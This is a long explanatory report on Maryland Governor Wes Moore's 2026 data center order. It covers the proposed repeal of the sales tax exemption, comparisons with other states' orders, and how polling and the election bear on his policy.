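The exemption does little for these workers. It requires a company to create five permanent jobs but sets no wage for construction workers. The Utility RELIEF Act includes a nonbinding statement that developers should hire Marylanders at prevailing wages, the standard local pay for each trade. LeRoy wanted the state to require prevailing wages and apprenticeships on every data center project.

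Unions therefore have a reason to oppose repeal if they think it would reduce construction. They could also gain if the state kept the exemption and attached wage requirements to it. In 2026, legislators considered adding energy requirements to the exemption. Senate Bill 992 would have required data centers to cut their electricity use at peak times or develop new energy sources, according to the Data Center Alliance of Maryland, but it did not get out of committee.

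### Would the data centers come anyway?

Supporters of repeal say that many data centers would come to Maryland without the exemption. Palakovich Carr pointed out that 35 of the 45 data centers she counted in the state operated without it. She thinks Maryland's location, fiber-optic cables and educated workforce are enough to attract them. But some of those 35 may have opened before 2020 or been too small to qualify, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do when choosing a site for $1 billion of servers.

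Aligned's experience is more relevant. The exemption was not enough to keep the company in Maryland in 2023, when it gave up on Frederick County because of the dispute over its generators. Aligned came back once Moore had changed the generator law, but this does not prove that it would have come back without the exemption.

The industry argues that developers can easily choose another state. In its testimony, *House Bill 560* (2026), the Data Center Alliance of Maryland described data center investment as "highly mobile within the region". Neighboring Virginia still has its exemption. In June 2026, its Democratic leaders agreed on a new, capped tax on data centers' power use but kept the existing tax breaks (Aton (2026), *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). Delaware has no sales tax.

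Moving is harder for a project that already has land, permits and a place in the queue for electricity. A developer cannot use the exemption where a county has paused or banned data centers. For now, repeal would therefore matter most at Eastalco, where developers have already spent heavily.

The table gives a rough estimate of how many projects Maryland could lose before repeal cost it more revenue than it raised. It combines the sales and property tax estimates above with a figure from the Maryland Tech Council's study, which estimated that a large data center would pay the state $14 million a year once it was running, or $70 million over five years. The table assumes that the $14 million excludes sales tax on servers and that the county gives no tax break of its own.

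| Revenue from one project over five years | Exemption stays | Repeal, and the project still comes | Repeal, and the project leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on $1 billion of servers | $0 | $60 million | $0 |
| Other state taxes | $70 million | $70 million | $0 |
| County property tax | $95 million | $95 million | $0 |
| Total | $165 million | $225 million | $0 |

The state would gain from repeal if more than 54% of the projects still came, since $70 million is 54% of $130 million. For the state and county together to gain, about 73% would have to come. A county with a large campus could therefore lose from repeal even if the state gained. These percentages would be lower if the industry's $14 million estimate is too high, and they leave out what data centers cost other electricity customers.

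Studies of other states suggest that exemptions do not pay for themselves. Virginia's legislative commission found in 2019 that the state got back 72 cents for every dollar of its exemption. LeRoy reported that Virginia now gets back 48 cents, and that a study for Georgia found a return of nine cents there. Maryland's taxes differ from those of both states, and Virginia's existing cluster gives companies reasons other than tax to build there. More than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions by March 2026, according to *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* by the Bloomberg Government reporter Daniel Moore (2026). As more states do so, developers have less to gain by leaving Maryland.

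Palakovich Carr also presented repeal as a way to stop subsidizing an industry that raises electricity bills. Repeal would end the subsidy but might do little to lower bills, because a developer that moves from Frederick County to Northern Virginia still adds to Marylanders' costs through PJM. Moore's Department of Commerce made this point against the bill, warning that Maryland could end up with the energy costs and none of the jobs.

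### Is it a hidden tax on everyone else?

Some opponents of repeal argue that a sales tax should apply only once, when a consumer buys the finished product. If a business also pays tax on what it needs to make the product, it may raise its price, and the customer then pays tax on the higher price. Economists call this tax pyramiding.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, gives an example in *More Data Center Chicanery* of how sales tax can build up along a chain of businesses. A data center leases servers to a cloud company, which hosts a newspaper's website. The newspaper sells advertising to a fitness company, which sells a subscription to a customer. Each business adds $25 to the cost. The customer pays $106 if a 6% tax applies only to the last sale, and $115.93 if it applies to all four.

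Repealing Maryland's exemption would tax only the data center's purchase of equipment, which comes before the first of the four sales. Even if equipment accounted for the data center's entire $25, the customer would pay $107.59, or 1.5% more than before. Many of the customers would live outside Maryland, because a data center in Frederick County can serve people anywhere. The union's claim that a state's own residents pay the tax is therefore exaggerated.

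A better argument concerns fairness. Maryland does not charge sales tax on machinery that a factory uses directly in production, and a data center uses its servers in much the same way. But an ordinary business pays the tax on servers for its own office. Legislators have to decide whether a data center is more like the factory or the office.

Maryland lawmakers have recently been willing to tax business purchases. In 2025 the state introduced a 3% tax on data and information technology services, which no nearby state has, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Maryland Seeks Carveouts on Tech Sales Tax to Avoid Job Loss* (2026). State Senator Katie Fry Hester proposed exempting services that businesses use as inputs, at a cost of about 37% of the expected revenue. The Senate declined to advance her bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Tech Tax Survives Repeal Efforts at Bill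 Deadline* (2026). If Maryland also repeals the data center exemption, a company there could pay 3% on cloud services whose price already includes some of the 6% tax on servers.

### What happens to companies that already have the exemption?

Palakovich Carr's 2026 bill would have ended the exemption on July 1, 2026, for everyone, including companies that expected to have it for up to 20 years. In February, seven months before Moore called for repeal, the Maryland Department of Commerce (2026) warned the House Ways and Means Committee in a letter of concern that companies at Eastalco would pay 6% more for hardware and might abandon half-finished buildings.

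A new bill could meet that objection by grandfathering existing projects so that they keep the benefit. But this would not meet Commerce's second objection, that taking away the state's tools for attracting data centers would hold back other industries that need computing nearby, such as biotechnology and quantum technology. Moore's call for repeal goes against this advice from his own department.

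Grandfathering would also reduce the revenue from repeal. If a company with 20 years of eligibility could keep buying replacement servers tax-free, Maryland might collect little from its largest data centers until the 2040s. Legislators could compromise by exempting the first set of servers and taxing the replacements. In the example above, the company would save $60 million in tax on the first set but pay $60 million each time it replaced them all. Because companies renew their certificates every year, legislators could also end the benefit at the next renewal, though companies would still complain that the state had broken its promise.

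The cutoff date also matters. Commerce was still accepting applications in November 2026. If a 2027 bill protects every company that holds a certificate when it passes, developers have a reason to apply now. A company must get its certificate before it buys equipment tax-free, but it has three years from its application to make the minimum investment.

### Has anyone announced a bill for 2027?

As of early December 2026, neither Moore nor any legislator appears to have announced a repeal bill for 2027. Moore promised to work with lawmakers on repeal during the coming year, but Gibson's report of the promise mentions no specific bill, effective date or protection for existing projects.

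Moore could have his administration introduce a bill, as it did with the generator bill in 2024, or support a legislator's. The Maryland General Assembly's *Sales and Use Tax and Property Tax* (2026) lists 21 sponsors from the 141-member House, but the bill never left the Ways and Means Committee. Moore's support could help a new bill get further, especially if Commerce no longer opposes it. Legislators may also have better information by then from the data center study they ordered over Moore's veto.

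## How does Maryland's order compare with those of other states?

The governors of New York, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Virginia all signed executive orders on data centers in the ten weeks before Moore did. His order gives state agencies less power over permits than the New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts orders do. But he wants to end Maryland's sales tax exemption completely, while Pennsylvania and Virginia have kept theirs. Maryland also already had a law making large users pay to connect to the grid.

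All five governors are Democrats, but Republicans were also turning against the industry's tax breaks. Ohio and Nebraska, which have Republican governors, limited theirs, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas promised to repeal his state's. Arizona's Democratic governor signed a three-year halt on new sales tax breaks in June, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*. Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium but created a council to recommend policy on large data centers (Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*).

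### New York's pause

On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the country's first statewide moratorium. The state's environmental agency may not issue discretionary permits for data centers that could use 50 MW or more. The pause does not cover local permits or state applications that were complete when Hochul signed the order. It also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

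Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it ends when the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. The order sets no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Anderson Kill, another law firm, notes that the final study is due within 12 months. If the study is late, the pause could last longer than a year.

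Hochul postponed the financial decisions. She asked the agency doing the study to consider a fund that would make data centers invest in the grid, and she promised to seek repeal of their sales tax exemption. Like Moore, she needs the legislature for a repeal.

### Pennsylvania's two permit tracks

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's order, signed on August 18, bars the state's environmental agency from issuing a permit for a new data center of more than 25 MW until the developer has every local zoning and land development approval. Previously, a developer could get state permits and start moving earth before the local government had approved the zoning. The director of the state's association of township supervisors told the news outlet Spotlight PA that local officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work has begun (Meyer (2026), in *What Shapiro’s new data center order does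 — and doesn’t*).

Shapiro also wants developers to accept standards he calls the GRID requirements. A developer that accepts them signs a legally binding agreement with the state that includes penalties for breaking it. The agency then reviews each permit application as it arrives and can issue permits one at a time.

A developer that refuses can still apply, but the agency will not start its review until the project has all its local approvals and any permission it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater. It will then not issue any permits until it has reviewed all the applications. A large project needs many permits, so one slow application could delay the rest for months.

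The Pennsylvania Governor's Office presented the standards as compulsory in *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), but the order itself, *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), leaves the slower track open. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) thinks the order may still act as a moratorium on projects that cannot meet its requirements.

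To meet the standards, a developer must supply the electric capacity its data center needs, invest at least $250 million, and create at least 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages and 50 well-paid jobs within about four years. Clean sources in Pennsylvania that can run when needed must provide 10% of the data center's energy at first and 32% by 2035.

Developers must also meet the standards to get Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption, which the state expects to cost more than $2 billion by mid-2031. Shapiro asked the legislature to add this condition, but it did not. He then told the Department of Revenue to add it through the program's guidelines, relying on the department's existing power to set forms and procedures. Moore has not tried anything similar with Maryland's exemption.

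### Massachusetts's conditions on permits

Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey took a more direct approach on September 8. Her order bars state agencies from issuing any permit for a new data center of more than 25 MW, or an expansion that adds more than 25 MW, unless the project conforms to expectations her administration published in June and the developer submits a community benefits agreement. The state's environmental justice office alone decides whether the agreement follows its guidelines, according to Pierce Atwood's *Governor Healey Issues Executive Order Establishing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026).

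The order also directs the state's environmental agency to require enough new clean electricity to cover a data center's annual use. Developers that fall short will pay into a fund that lowers the cost of electricity for all customers. The agency has until December 31 to set up the payments.

A 100 MW data center running at 80% of capacity on average uses about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year (100 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). In Massachusetts, its developer would have to buy that much new clean electricity or pay for the shortfall. In Pennsylvania, a developer that accepted the standards would need about 70,000 megawatt-hours from qualifying clean sources at first and 224,000 by 2035. The principles in Maryland's order include limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but no published account of the order gives a figure for them.

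### Virginia's new requirements

Virginia matters most to Maryland because the two states share a grid and compete for some of the same projects. Its governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed Executive Order 22 on September 18 and announced further proposals alongside it (Heckt, 2026, *Spanberger presents slate of data center regulation proposals*). She did not pause construction. In July, she had rejected data center bans as "walking away from the table" (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans*).

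Virginia's order limits the help that the state's economic development agency can give to large new projects and calls for reviews of noise and water use. It also bars state agencies from signing new nondisclosure agreements that hide important facts about a project, such as its public incentives or the resources it would need. Local governments, which often negotiate with developers themselves, can still sign such agreements (All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026)).

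Spanberger's plan would also end automatic local approval for data centers above 25 MW, according to *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia's Data Center Boom* (Krishnan, 2026). Automatic approval lets a developer build on suitably zoned land without a vote on its project. Ending it would give Virginia communities more control, but Spanberger will probably need the legislature's help, and she plans to ask it for new data center laws in 2027.

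Virginia had already made its biggest change, a tax on the electricity that data centers consume. The tax took effect on July 1, and the state first collected it in September, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax* puts the revenue at $1.2 billion over two years. That is about $600 million a year, less than 40% of the $1.6 billion that the industry's sales tax exemption, which remains in place, cost the state in 2025.

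Virginia regulators have also ordered data centers and other large users to pay for certain new transmission projects that those users make necessary (FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*). The order should protect Virginia households, but it probably does little for Marylanders, because PJM sets Maryland's share of regional power line costs.

### Where is Maryland stricter or weaker?

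The table includes laws and regulators' decisions as well as the governors' orders, since the orders alone would leave out much of what Maryland and Virginia have done.

| State | Pause on permits | Local approval | Secrecy agreements | Who pays for the grid | Tax exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes, at 50 MW or more | No change; local permits can continue | No ban reported | State is considering a fund that data centers would pay into | Governor wants repeal |
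| Pennsylvania | No, but a slower process for developers that refuse the standards | Developers need it before they can get state permits | State agencies cannot sign them | Developers that accept the standards pay the full cost | Only for developers that meet the standards |
| Massachusetts | Only for projects that miss the requirements | No change reported, but developers need a community benefits agreement | No ban reported | Developers buy new clean power or pay into a fund for all customers | No change reported |
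| Virginia | No | Governor wants to end automatic approval above 25 MW | State agencies cannot sign new ones that hide important facts | Large users pay for certain new transmission projects | Remains, alongside a new electricity tax |
| Maryland | No | Counties have the final say | State agencies cannot sign them | Large users pay for upgrades needed to connect them | Governor wants repeal |

Maryland's order is weakest on permits, because a developer can still get them after an unfavorable review. In Massachusetts, agencies would have to refuse permits to a developer that did not meet the state's expectations. Pennsylvania would slow such a developer's project and deny it the tax exemption. New York would not issue the permits until its study was finished, even if the developer had done everything right.

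Maryland's 2026 utility law offers faster permits to data centers that meet most of their own capacity needs, so it uses some of the same incentives as Pennsylvania. But a Maryland developer that turns down the offer goes through the ordinary process, while Pennsylvania has made the process harder for developers that decline.

Maryland and Pennsylvania are more similar on local control than they appear. Pennsylvania has made it a rule that developers get zoning approval before state permits. Maryland developers generally need to follow the same order, and counties can reject a project in either case.

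Maryland's ban on secrecy agreements is similar to those in Pennsylvania and Virginia, which also apply to state agencies. Pennsylvania's ban does not cancel agreements the state had already signed, according to Meyer.

Pennsylvania's standards require developers to pay for new power plants and transmission lines as well as local connections, but they apply only to developers that accept them. For other developers, Shapiro's order directs a state lawyer to press the utility commission for new rules, including one that would cut power to data centers before other customers in an emergency. Maryland requires all large users to pay, but only for connection upgrades. That requirement is set by statute, so a later governor cannot withdraw it.

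Moore's position on the tax exemption is stricter than Shapiro's or Spanberger's and about the same as Hochul's. But for now, a company that qualifies in Maryland still gets the full benefit, while one applying in Pennsylvania must first accept the new standards. If the General Assembly rejects repeal in 2027, Maryland's policy will be more generous than Pennsylvania's.

Maryland's order also does less to track data centers after they open. Its dashboard will show expected electricity and water use at proposed sites. Pennsylvania's order enforces a law requiring operating data centers to report how much they actually used each month, and the first reports under the order are due by July 1, 2027. Massachusetts also plans to require annual reports from operating data centers.

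The states also differ on backup generators. Pennsylvania's environmental agency must examine whether its rules adequately account for the combined pollution from generators at neighboring sites. Maryland does not add up that pollution when the data centers are unrelated. Virginia Governor Spanberger has signed a law with stricter requirements for backup generators, according to her office.

### Have any of the orders changed?

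New York's rules are the most likely to change soon. In June its legislature passed a bill with a moratorium that would apply from 20 MW instead of 50, along with separate electric and water rates for data centers and public hearings on future permits. Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an executive order was the fastest way to act. In early September she had still not decided whether to sign the bill (Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that she would veto it by the end of the year.

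In early September, Mon Valley Independent's *Data center projects in Pa. face stronger scrutiny after Shapiro’s executive order* (2026) described a lawsuit over Pennsylvania's order as only a possibility. When asked at the signing whether he had the authority to issue the order, Shapiro answered, "Without question," but under its terms, the rest would survive if a court struck down one part. The tax condition looks vulnerable because Shapiro imposed it after legislators had not. The state could defend the environmental rules by citing the right to clean air and pure water in Pennsylvania's constitution, which recent court decisions have strengthened, according to the Mon Valley Independent.

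Massachusetts may have more trouble defending its order. Pierce Atwood, a law firm that advises on land use, warned that an executive order cannot amend state law or bypass the normal process for making regulations. A developer that meets every statutory requirement could argue that Healey has no power to withhold its permit for failing to meet additional ones. Her order tells agencies to amend their regulations, which would give the additional requirements a firmer legal basis, but it took effect before they had done so.

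Maryland's order gives developers less to challenge. A company would have trouble showing that an unfavorable review had harmed it if the state still issued its permits and the county still made the final decision. Moore avoided much of the legal risk that Shapiro and Healey took, but his agencies also have less power to make a developer change its plans.

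## What did the UMBC poll find, and did public opinion change Moore's mind?

More than three-quarters of likely voters in Maryland oppose new data centers, according to a poll by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). UMBC published the data center results on October 8, two weeks after Moore signed his September order, so the poll did not prompt it. Public opinion probably did influence him through an August poll, the June primaries and the spread of county moratoriums. But Moore was already setting conditions for data centers in February, before most of this happened, and he never adopted the pause that many opponents wanted.

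### How did UMBC conduct the poll?

UMBC's Institute of Politics surveyed 776 likely voters from September 22 to 27, 2026. Likely voters are the people a pollster expects to vote, a narrower group than residents or registered voters. The institute released the results in three parts on October 6, 7 and 8 (UMBC Institute of Politics, *The UMBC Poll*, 2026). Wood (2026) reported in *Most Maryland residents don’t want new data centers, UMBC poll finds* that more than three-quarters of respondents opposed new data centers in the state and in their own communities.

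Concern about electricity bills could explain why opposition was so high both to nearby data centers and to those elsewhere in Maryland, because a data center can raise a family's bill from the other end of the state. If people had mainly objected to having one near them, far fewer would have opposed those elsewhere.

The UMBC Institute of Politics (2026) drew a random sample of landline and cell phone numbers, county by county. About 65% of respondents answered online after receiving a text message. Interviewers called the rest, mostly on cell phones. The institute then weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education and region to match the people it expected to vote. For example, if young people made up 6% of expected voters but only 3% of respondents, each young person's answer would count double.

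### How reliable is the result?

The poll's margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. For a simple random sample, pollsters calculate it as:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of people who give a particular answer and *n* is the sample size. Pollsters usually set *p* at 0.5, which produces the largest margin. With 776 people, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 776), or about 0.035. If the institute repeated the poll many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.5 points of the true figure.

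The margin is a little smaller, about 3 points, for an answer that 75% of people give, so the true share would probably be between 72% and 78%. The poll would have to be wrong by 25 points, about seven times the margin UMBC reported, for opponents to make up only half of likely voters.

The institute's website gives a margin of error of 3.8 points instead of 3.5. The larger figure might account for weighting, which makes a poll somewhat less precise because some answers count more than others. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that a majority of likely voters oppose new data centers.

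A poll can be wrong in ways the margin of error doesn't cover. For example, people who dislike data centers might be more willing to answer a survey. But this survey also covered the governor's race, primary elections and congressional districts, so it would not have attracted only people with strong views on data centers. If only half of likely voters were opponents, they would have to be three times as likely as everyone else to respond in order to make up three-quarters of respondents.

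The poll is much less precise about individual parts of the state. The western region, which includes Frederick County, made up 9% of the sample, or about 70 people, so its margin of error is nearly 12 points. For southern Maryland, which includes Calvert County, the margin is about 13 points. The poll could therefore miss a large difference between people who live near proposed data centers and people who don't.

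Even a large lead in a poll can disappear by the time people vote. In the institute's poll, 53% opposed and 25% supported Question 3, a constitutional amendment to loosen the rules for drawing congressional districts. Voters approved it on November 3 (Blair, 2026, *Gov. Wes Moore celebrates reelection win*). The institute had described the amendment in plain language instead of using the ballot text, and warned that wording can affect responses. The campaign may also have persuaded people, and 19% had been undecided. Opposition to data centers was much higher than opposition to Question 3, but there has been no statewide vote on data centers.

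### What can't the poll show?

Wood's headline referred to Maryland "residents," while CBS News' *UMBC poll finds more than 75% of Maryland voters oppose new data centers* referred to voters. "Likely voters" is more accurate because the poll left out people who cannot vote or probably won't, and their views might differ.

A poll in Pennsylvania suggests that opposition may vary with age. In August 2026, six in ten likely voters there opposed building data centers for AI in the United States, as did eight in ten of the youngest likely voters, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). Young adults are generally less likely to vote than older ones, so if young Marylanders have similar views, a poll of all residents might find even more opposition.

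Opposition to new data centers also does not show which policy people want. Some opponents might want a permanent ban, while others might accept data centers that paid for their own power and were built away from homes. Moore and the groups demanding a moratorium could both cite the UMBC result as support.

An Oregon poll covered policy more directly. Two-thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, and nearly 75% opposed tax breaks for data centers (VanderHart, 2026). If Marylanders feel the same way, Moore chose the more popular of the two policies when he called for repealing the sales tax exemption, but a pause would also have been popular.

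### Could an earlier poll have influenced Moore?

UMBC began its interviews the day before Moore signed the order and finished four days after, so he could not have seen the results before signing it. Some respondents may have heard about the order before they answered, but it evidently did not persuade most of them to welcome new data centers.

A year earlier, in October 2025, the UMBC Institute of Politics had asked about data centers in a list of concerns about AI. In that poll, 51% of respondents expressed concern about data centers' environmental impact, compared with 81% for misinformation and 55% for the loss of jobs to automation. The list did not include data centers' effect on electricity bills. In March 2026, the institute asked Marylanders how they reacted to their monthly electricity bills (UMBC Institute of Politics, 2026).

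A poll published on August 11, six weeks before the order, is more likely to have influenced Moore. Zenith Research surveyed 800 likely voters from July 27 to August 3. A public affairs firm and a prominent Annapolis lobbying firm commissioned the poll, according to News From The States' *Poll* (2026), so people in state politics probably knew about it.

Three-quarters of those voters were very or somewhat concerned about the effects of data centers in Maryland, and 47% were very concerned. WCBM's *Poll* reported that electricity use and higher bills were the top issue for 39% of the concerned voters. Another 21% chose the environment, 12% chose AI's effects on jobs and society, and 9% chose water use. Smaller shares chose noise, property values and the loss of open space.

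The poll also asked voters to choose up to two priorities for Moore and the General Assembly over the next year. Lower electricity and utility bills came first, with 40%, ahead of jobs and economic growth with 32%. In the previous year, 42% of voters had struggled to pay an electricity bill. Because voters connected data centers with these bills, Moore had a reason to act on data centers even if he thought few people would vote on that issue alone.

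Someone who is somewhat concerned about data centers might still support one with strict conditions. Yet the share who opposed new data centers in September was at least as large as the share who were concerned in August. Opposition may have grown in between, or most people who were concerned may already have been opponents. We can't tell which from these polls because their questions were different.

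Opposition was growing nationally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 61% of Americans opposed having a data center built in their area, up 12 points in four months. Their views of AI in general had barely changed over the same period, so something about the data centers themselves probably caused the increase.

| Place | Interviews | People surveyed | Result |
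|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% oppose a data center in their area |
| Maryland | July 27–August 3, 2026 | 800 likely voters | About 75% are very or somewhat concerned about data centers |
| Pennsylvania | August 17–21, 2026 | Likely voters | About 60% oppose building data centers for AI in the United States |
| Maryland | September 22–27, 2026 | 776 likely voters | More than 75% oppose new data centers in the state and in their communities |

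Maryland's result is the highest in the table, but this does not prove that Marylanders dislike data centers more than other Americans do. The surveys used different questions, and the national one included people who were unlikely to vote.

Moore also had evidence of public opinion besides polls. In the June primaries, several local politicians who had supported data centers lost, including three Calvert County commissioners. Candidates of both parties overwhelmingly supported regulating data centers in a voter guide published before the primaries, The Daily Record reported. Yonelle Moore Lee, a Democrat running for the House of Delegates in Charles County, and Dianna Palmer, a Republican running in Washington County, complained about rising energy bills.

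### What did Moore say about data centers in 2026?

Moore's position changed in stages. Around the start of the year, he was already rejecting the choice between unlimited data center growth and none. He had also joined other governors in proposing that PJM give data centers incentives to bring their own power generation, according to Condon.

In his State of the State address on February 11, Moore said he would support new data centers only if they hired local workers, involved communities and local governments, and covered their own energy costs, according to The Daily Record's *What new initiatives did Moore announce in his State of the State*. But he still wanted the industry to grow. "We will not choose between affordability and innovation," he said.

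The conditions came six months before the August poll and four months before the primaries, so neither can explain them. Rising electricity bills are a better explanation, because Moore had already promised to make energy more affordable.

In May, Moore signed the Utility RELIEF Act, which put the February condition on energy costs partly into practice. He also worked with other governors in PJM's region on costs that state law could not control. In a statement on that effort, his office said PJM should work with the states as they developed laws to keep data center costs from shifting to consumers.

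In mid-August, Moore told a conference of county officials that taxpayers should not have to pay for infrastructure needed by major energy users, and that local governments should have the final say on projects. The first point extended his February argument about energy costs. The second had become more important since then because so many counties were using their zoning powers to stop data centers.

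Conduit Street noted that state law did not yet fully address either point. The September order covered local control but not the costs that developers create for counties.

Moore's call to repeal the tax exemption was a sharper break. His Department of Commerce had opposed a repeal bill in February. The accounts of his February and August speeches in The Daily Record and Conduit Street do not mention the exemption. If he already favored repeal when he spoke to the counties, he did not make it a main point of his speech.

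Moore's office presented the September order as a continuation of his earlier policy, saying he was "codifying" a framework for responsible development. That description is fair for the parts about ratepayers and community involvement, both of which he had raised in February, but it does not explain why he changed his administration's position on the exemption.

A state study may also have influenced the order. Legislators had required the study over Moore's veto, and it was due on September 1, according to Spotlight PA (2026). If Moore's staff received it on time, they had three weeks to consider its findings. But he had complained in his veto letter about waiting for reports, so he may not have waited for this one.

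### Did Moore need to change course to win reelection?

Moore signed the order less than six weeks before the November 3 election against Republican Dan Cox, whom he had beaten in 2022. In the same UMBC poll that asked about data centers, Moore led Cox by 51% to 24%, with 14% undecided (Kosmas, 2026, *UMBC Poll*). Even if all the undecided voters had chosen Cox, he would have had only 38%.

The order probably did not produce much of that lead, since interviews began the day before Moore signed it. He also led 40% to 14% among voters who belonged to neither party, according to WCBM's *New UMBC Poll finds Moore with wide lead over Cox*. He did not appear to need a new data center policy to beat Cox.

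But many of Moore's supporters opposed new data centers. If more than 75% of likely voters opposed them and 51% supported Moore, at least 26% must have done both, because the two groups add up to more than 126%. That is at least half of Moore's supporters, and the real share was probably higher, since 26% is the minimum possible overlap.

Moore also had some Democrats left to win over. Among Democratic likely voters, 72% supported him and only 4% backed Cox. Most of the rest were undecided or preferred a minor candidate. A Democrat unhappy with Moore's record on data centers was therefore more likely to skip the race or vote for someone like Green Party candidate Andy Ellis than to vote for Cox.

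In July, Ellis urged the General Assembly to pass a statewide ban on new data centers in an August special session, with enough votes to override a veto. He argued in the Ellis/Andrews campaign's *Green Party Candidate for Governor Andy Ellis Calls on General Assembly* (2026) that primary voters had just removed politicians who favored data centers. The campaign's *It's Time To Ban New Data Centers in Maryland* had also reminded voters of Moore's promise to "supercharge" the industry. Ellis had 3% in the UMBC poll, so he was no threat to Moore by himself, but his argument appealed to many more voters than his party did.

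Cox also criticized Moore's order. The Baltimore television station WBFF covered his criticism in a story about a statewide data center ban, which suggests that Cox wanted the state to go further than Moore had. This would have made it risky for Moore to say nothing. With his own policy, Moore could tell voters worried about data centers that he was acting, without accepting either opponent's position.

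Even with a safe lead, Moore had another reason to care about the issue, because other Democrats were on the same ballot. The June primaries had shown that local candidates could lose over data centers. After the election, Blair reported, Moore declared that "the days of having a governor with no coattails are over," meaning that his popularity had helped other Democrats win. He was boasting after the fact, but the remark suggests that he was thinking about more than his own race.

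Moore defeated Dan Cox to win a second term (CBS News, *Wes Moore defeats Dan Cox to win second term as Maryland governor*), and Democrats won the other statewide races (Elliott, 2026, *Gov. Wes Moore, Maryland Democrats, Hand Republicans Statewide Shutouts*). The result suggests that opposition to data centers was not enough to turn most voters against a governor who had once promoted them. It does not show that voters approved of his data center policy, because Maryland is heavily Democratic and people had many other reasons to choose between Moore and Cox.

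The election explains the timing of the order better than its contents. Moore had already adopted much of the policy by August, but a governor with no election coming might have waited for the legislature to return in January before calling for repeal. His actions in that session should be better evidence of how committed he is, because Maryland governors cannot serve more than two terms in a row and he will no longer be seeking votes for this office.

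### How much did unions and environmentalists matter?

Construction unions wanted the work that data centers provide, while environmental groups wanted the state to slow or stop new projects. Moore faced the same disagreement in 2024 and sided with the unions and the industry on the generator bill, so the disagreement alone cannot explain why he acted differently in 2026.

By then, many others had joined environmentalists in opposing data centers, including farmers, homeowners, Republican candidates and people worried about their electricity bills. The environmental groups had also become more critical of Moore. In July, Food & Water Watch's *Governor Wes Moore's 6 Worst Moves on Climate* (2026) criticized his handling of data centers and his veto of a study of what major polluters should pay for climate damage.

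The pressure from both sides that Willis and Wintrode described helps explain why Moore did not include a pause, which would have taken work away from union members.

Repealing the tax exemption fits this explanation less well, because it could also eliminate construction jobs. Moore may have thought few developers would leave, or that unions cared less about a tax break for equipment than about keeping projects moving.

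The state budget gave him another reason to support repeal. Maryland faced a projected gap of $3 billion, and only 11% of voters in the August poll favored raising the sales tax on goods to help close it. Ending a tax break for large technology companies would have been easier to defend than raising that tax. But by Palakovich Carr's figures, the exemption cost less than 0.4% of the gap in 2024, so repeal would not have closed it unless data center construction grew greatly.

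### Did Moore follow other governors?

Moore signed his order after four other Democratic governors had signed theirs, beginning with Hochul in New York. The day after she signed hers, Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other Democrats could copy her approach of using executive power immediately while still negotiating legislation.

Moore did something similar when he paired his order with a promise to work with lawmakers on repeal. But he did not copy the most important part of Hochul's order, the pause on permits.

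Some similarities between the orders are weak evidence of copying. Maryland, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts all use a threshold of about 25 MW, but Maryland had already put that number in the Utility RELIEF Act in May. Moore also called for local governments to have the final say a few days before Shapiro signed Pennsylvania's order. Copying is more likely for the ban on secret agreements, because Pennsylvania and Virginia had both announced similar bans in the previous five weeks, although Maryland legislators had considered a bill on the subject earlier in the year.

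The other governors may have influenced Moore more by making new rules less risky. In 2024, he argued that Maryland needed to compete with its neighbors for data centers. If Maryland had tightened its rules alone, developers could have moved to Pennsylvania or Virginia. By September 23, both states had announced new requirements. This made it easier for Moore to order a state review, but it helped less with repealing Maryland's sales tax exemption, because Pennsylvania and Virginia were keeping theirs.
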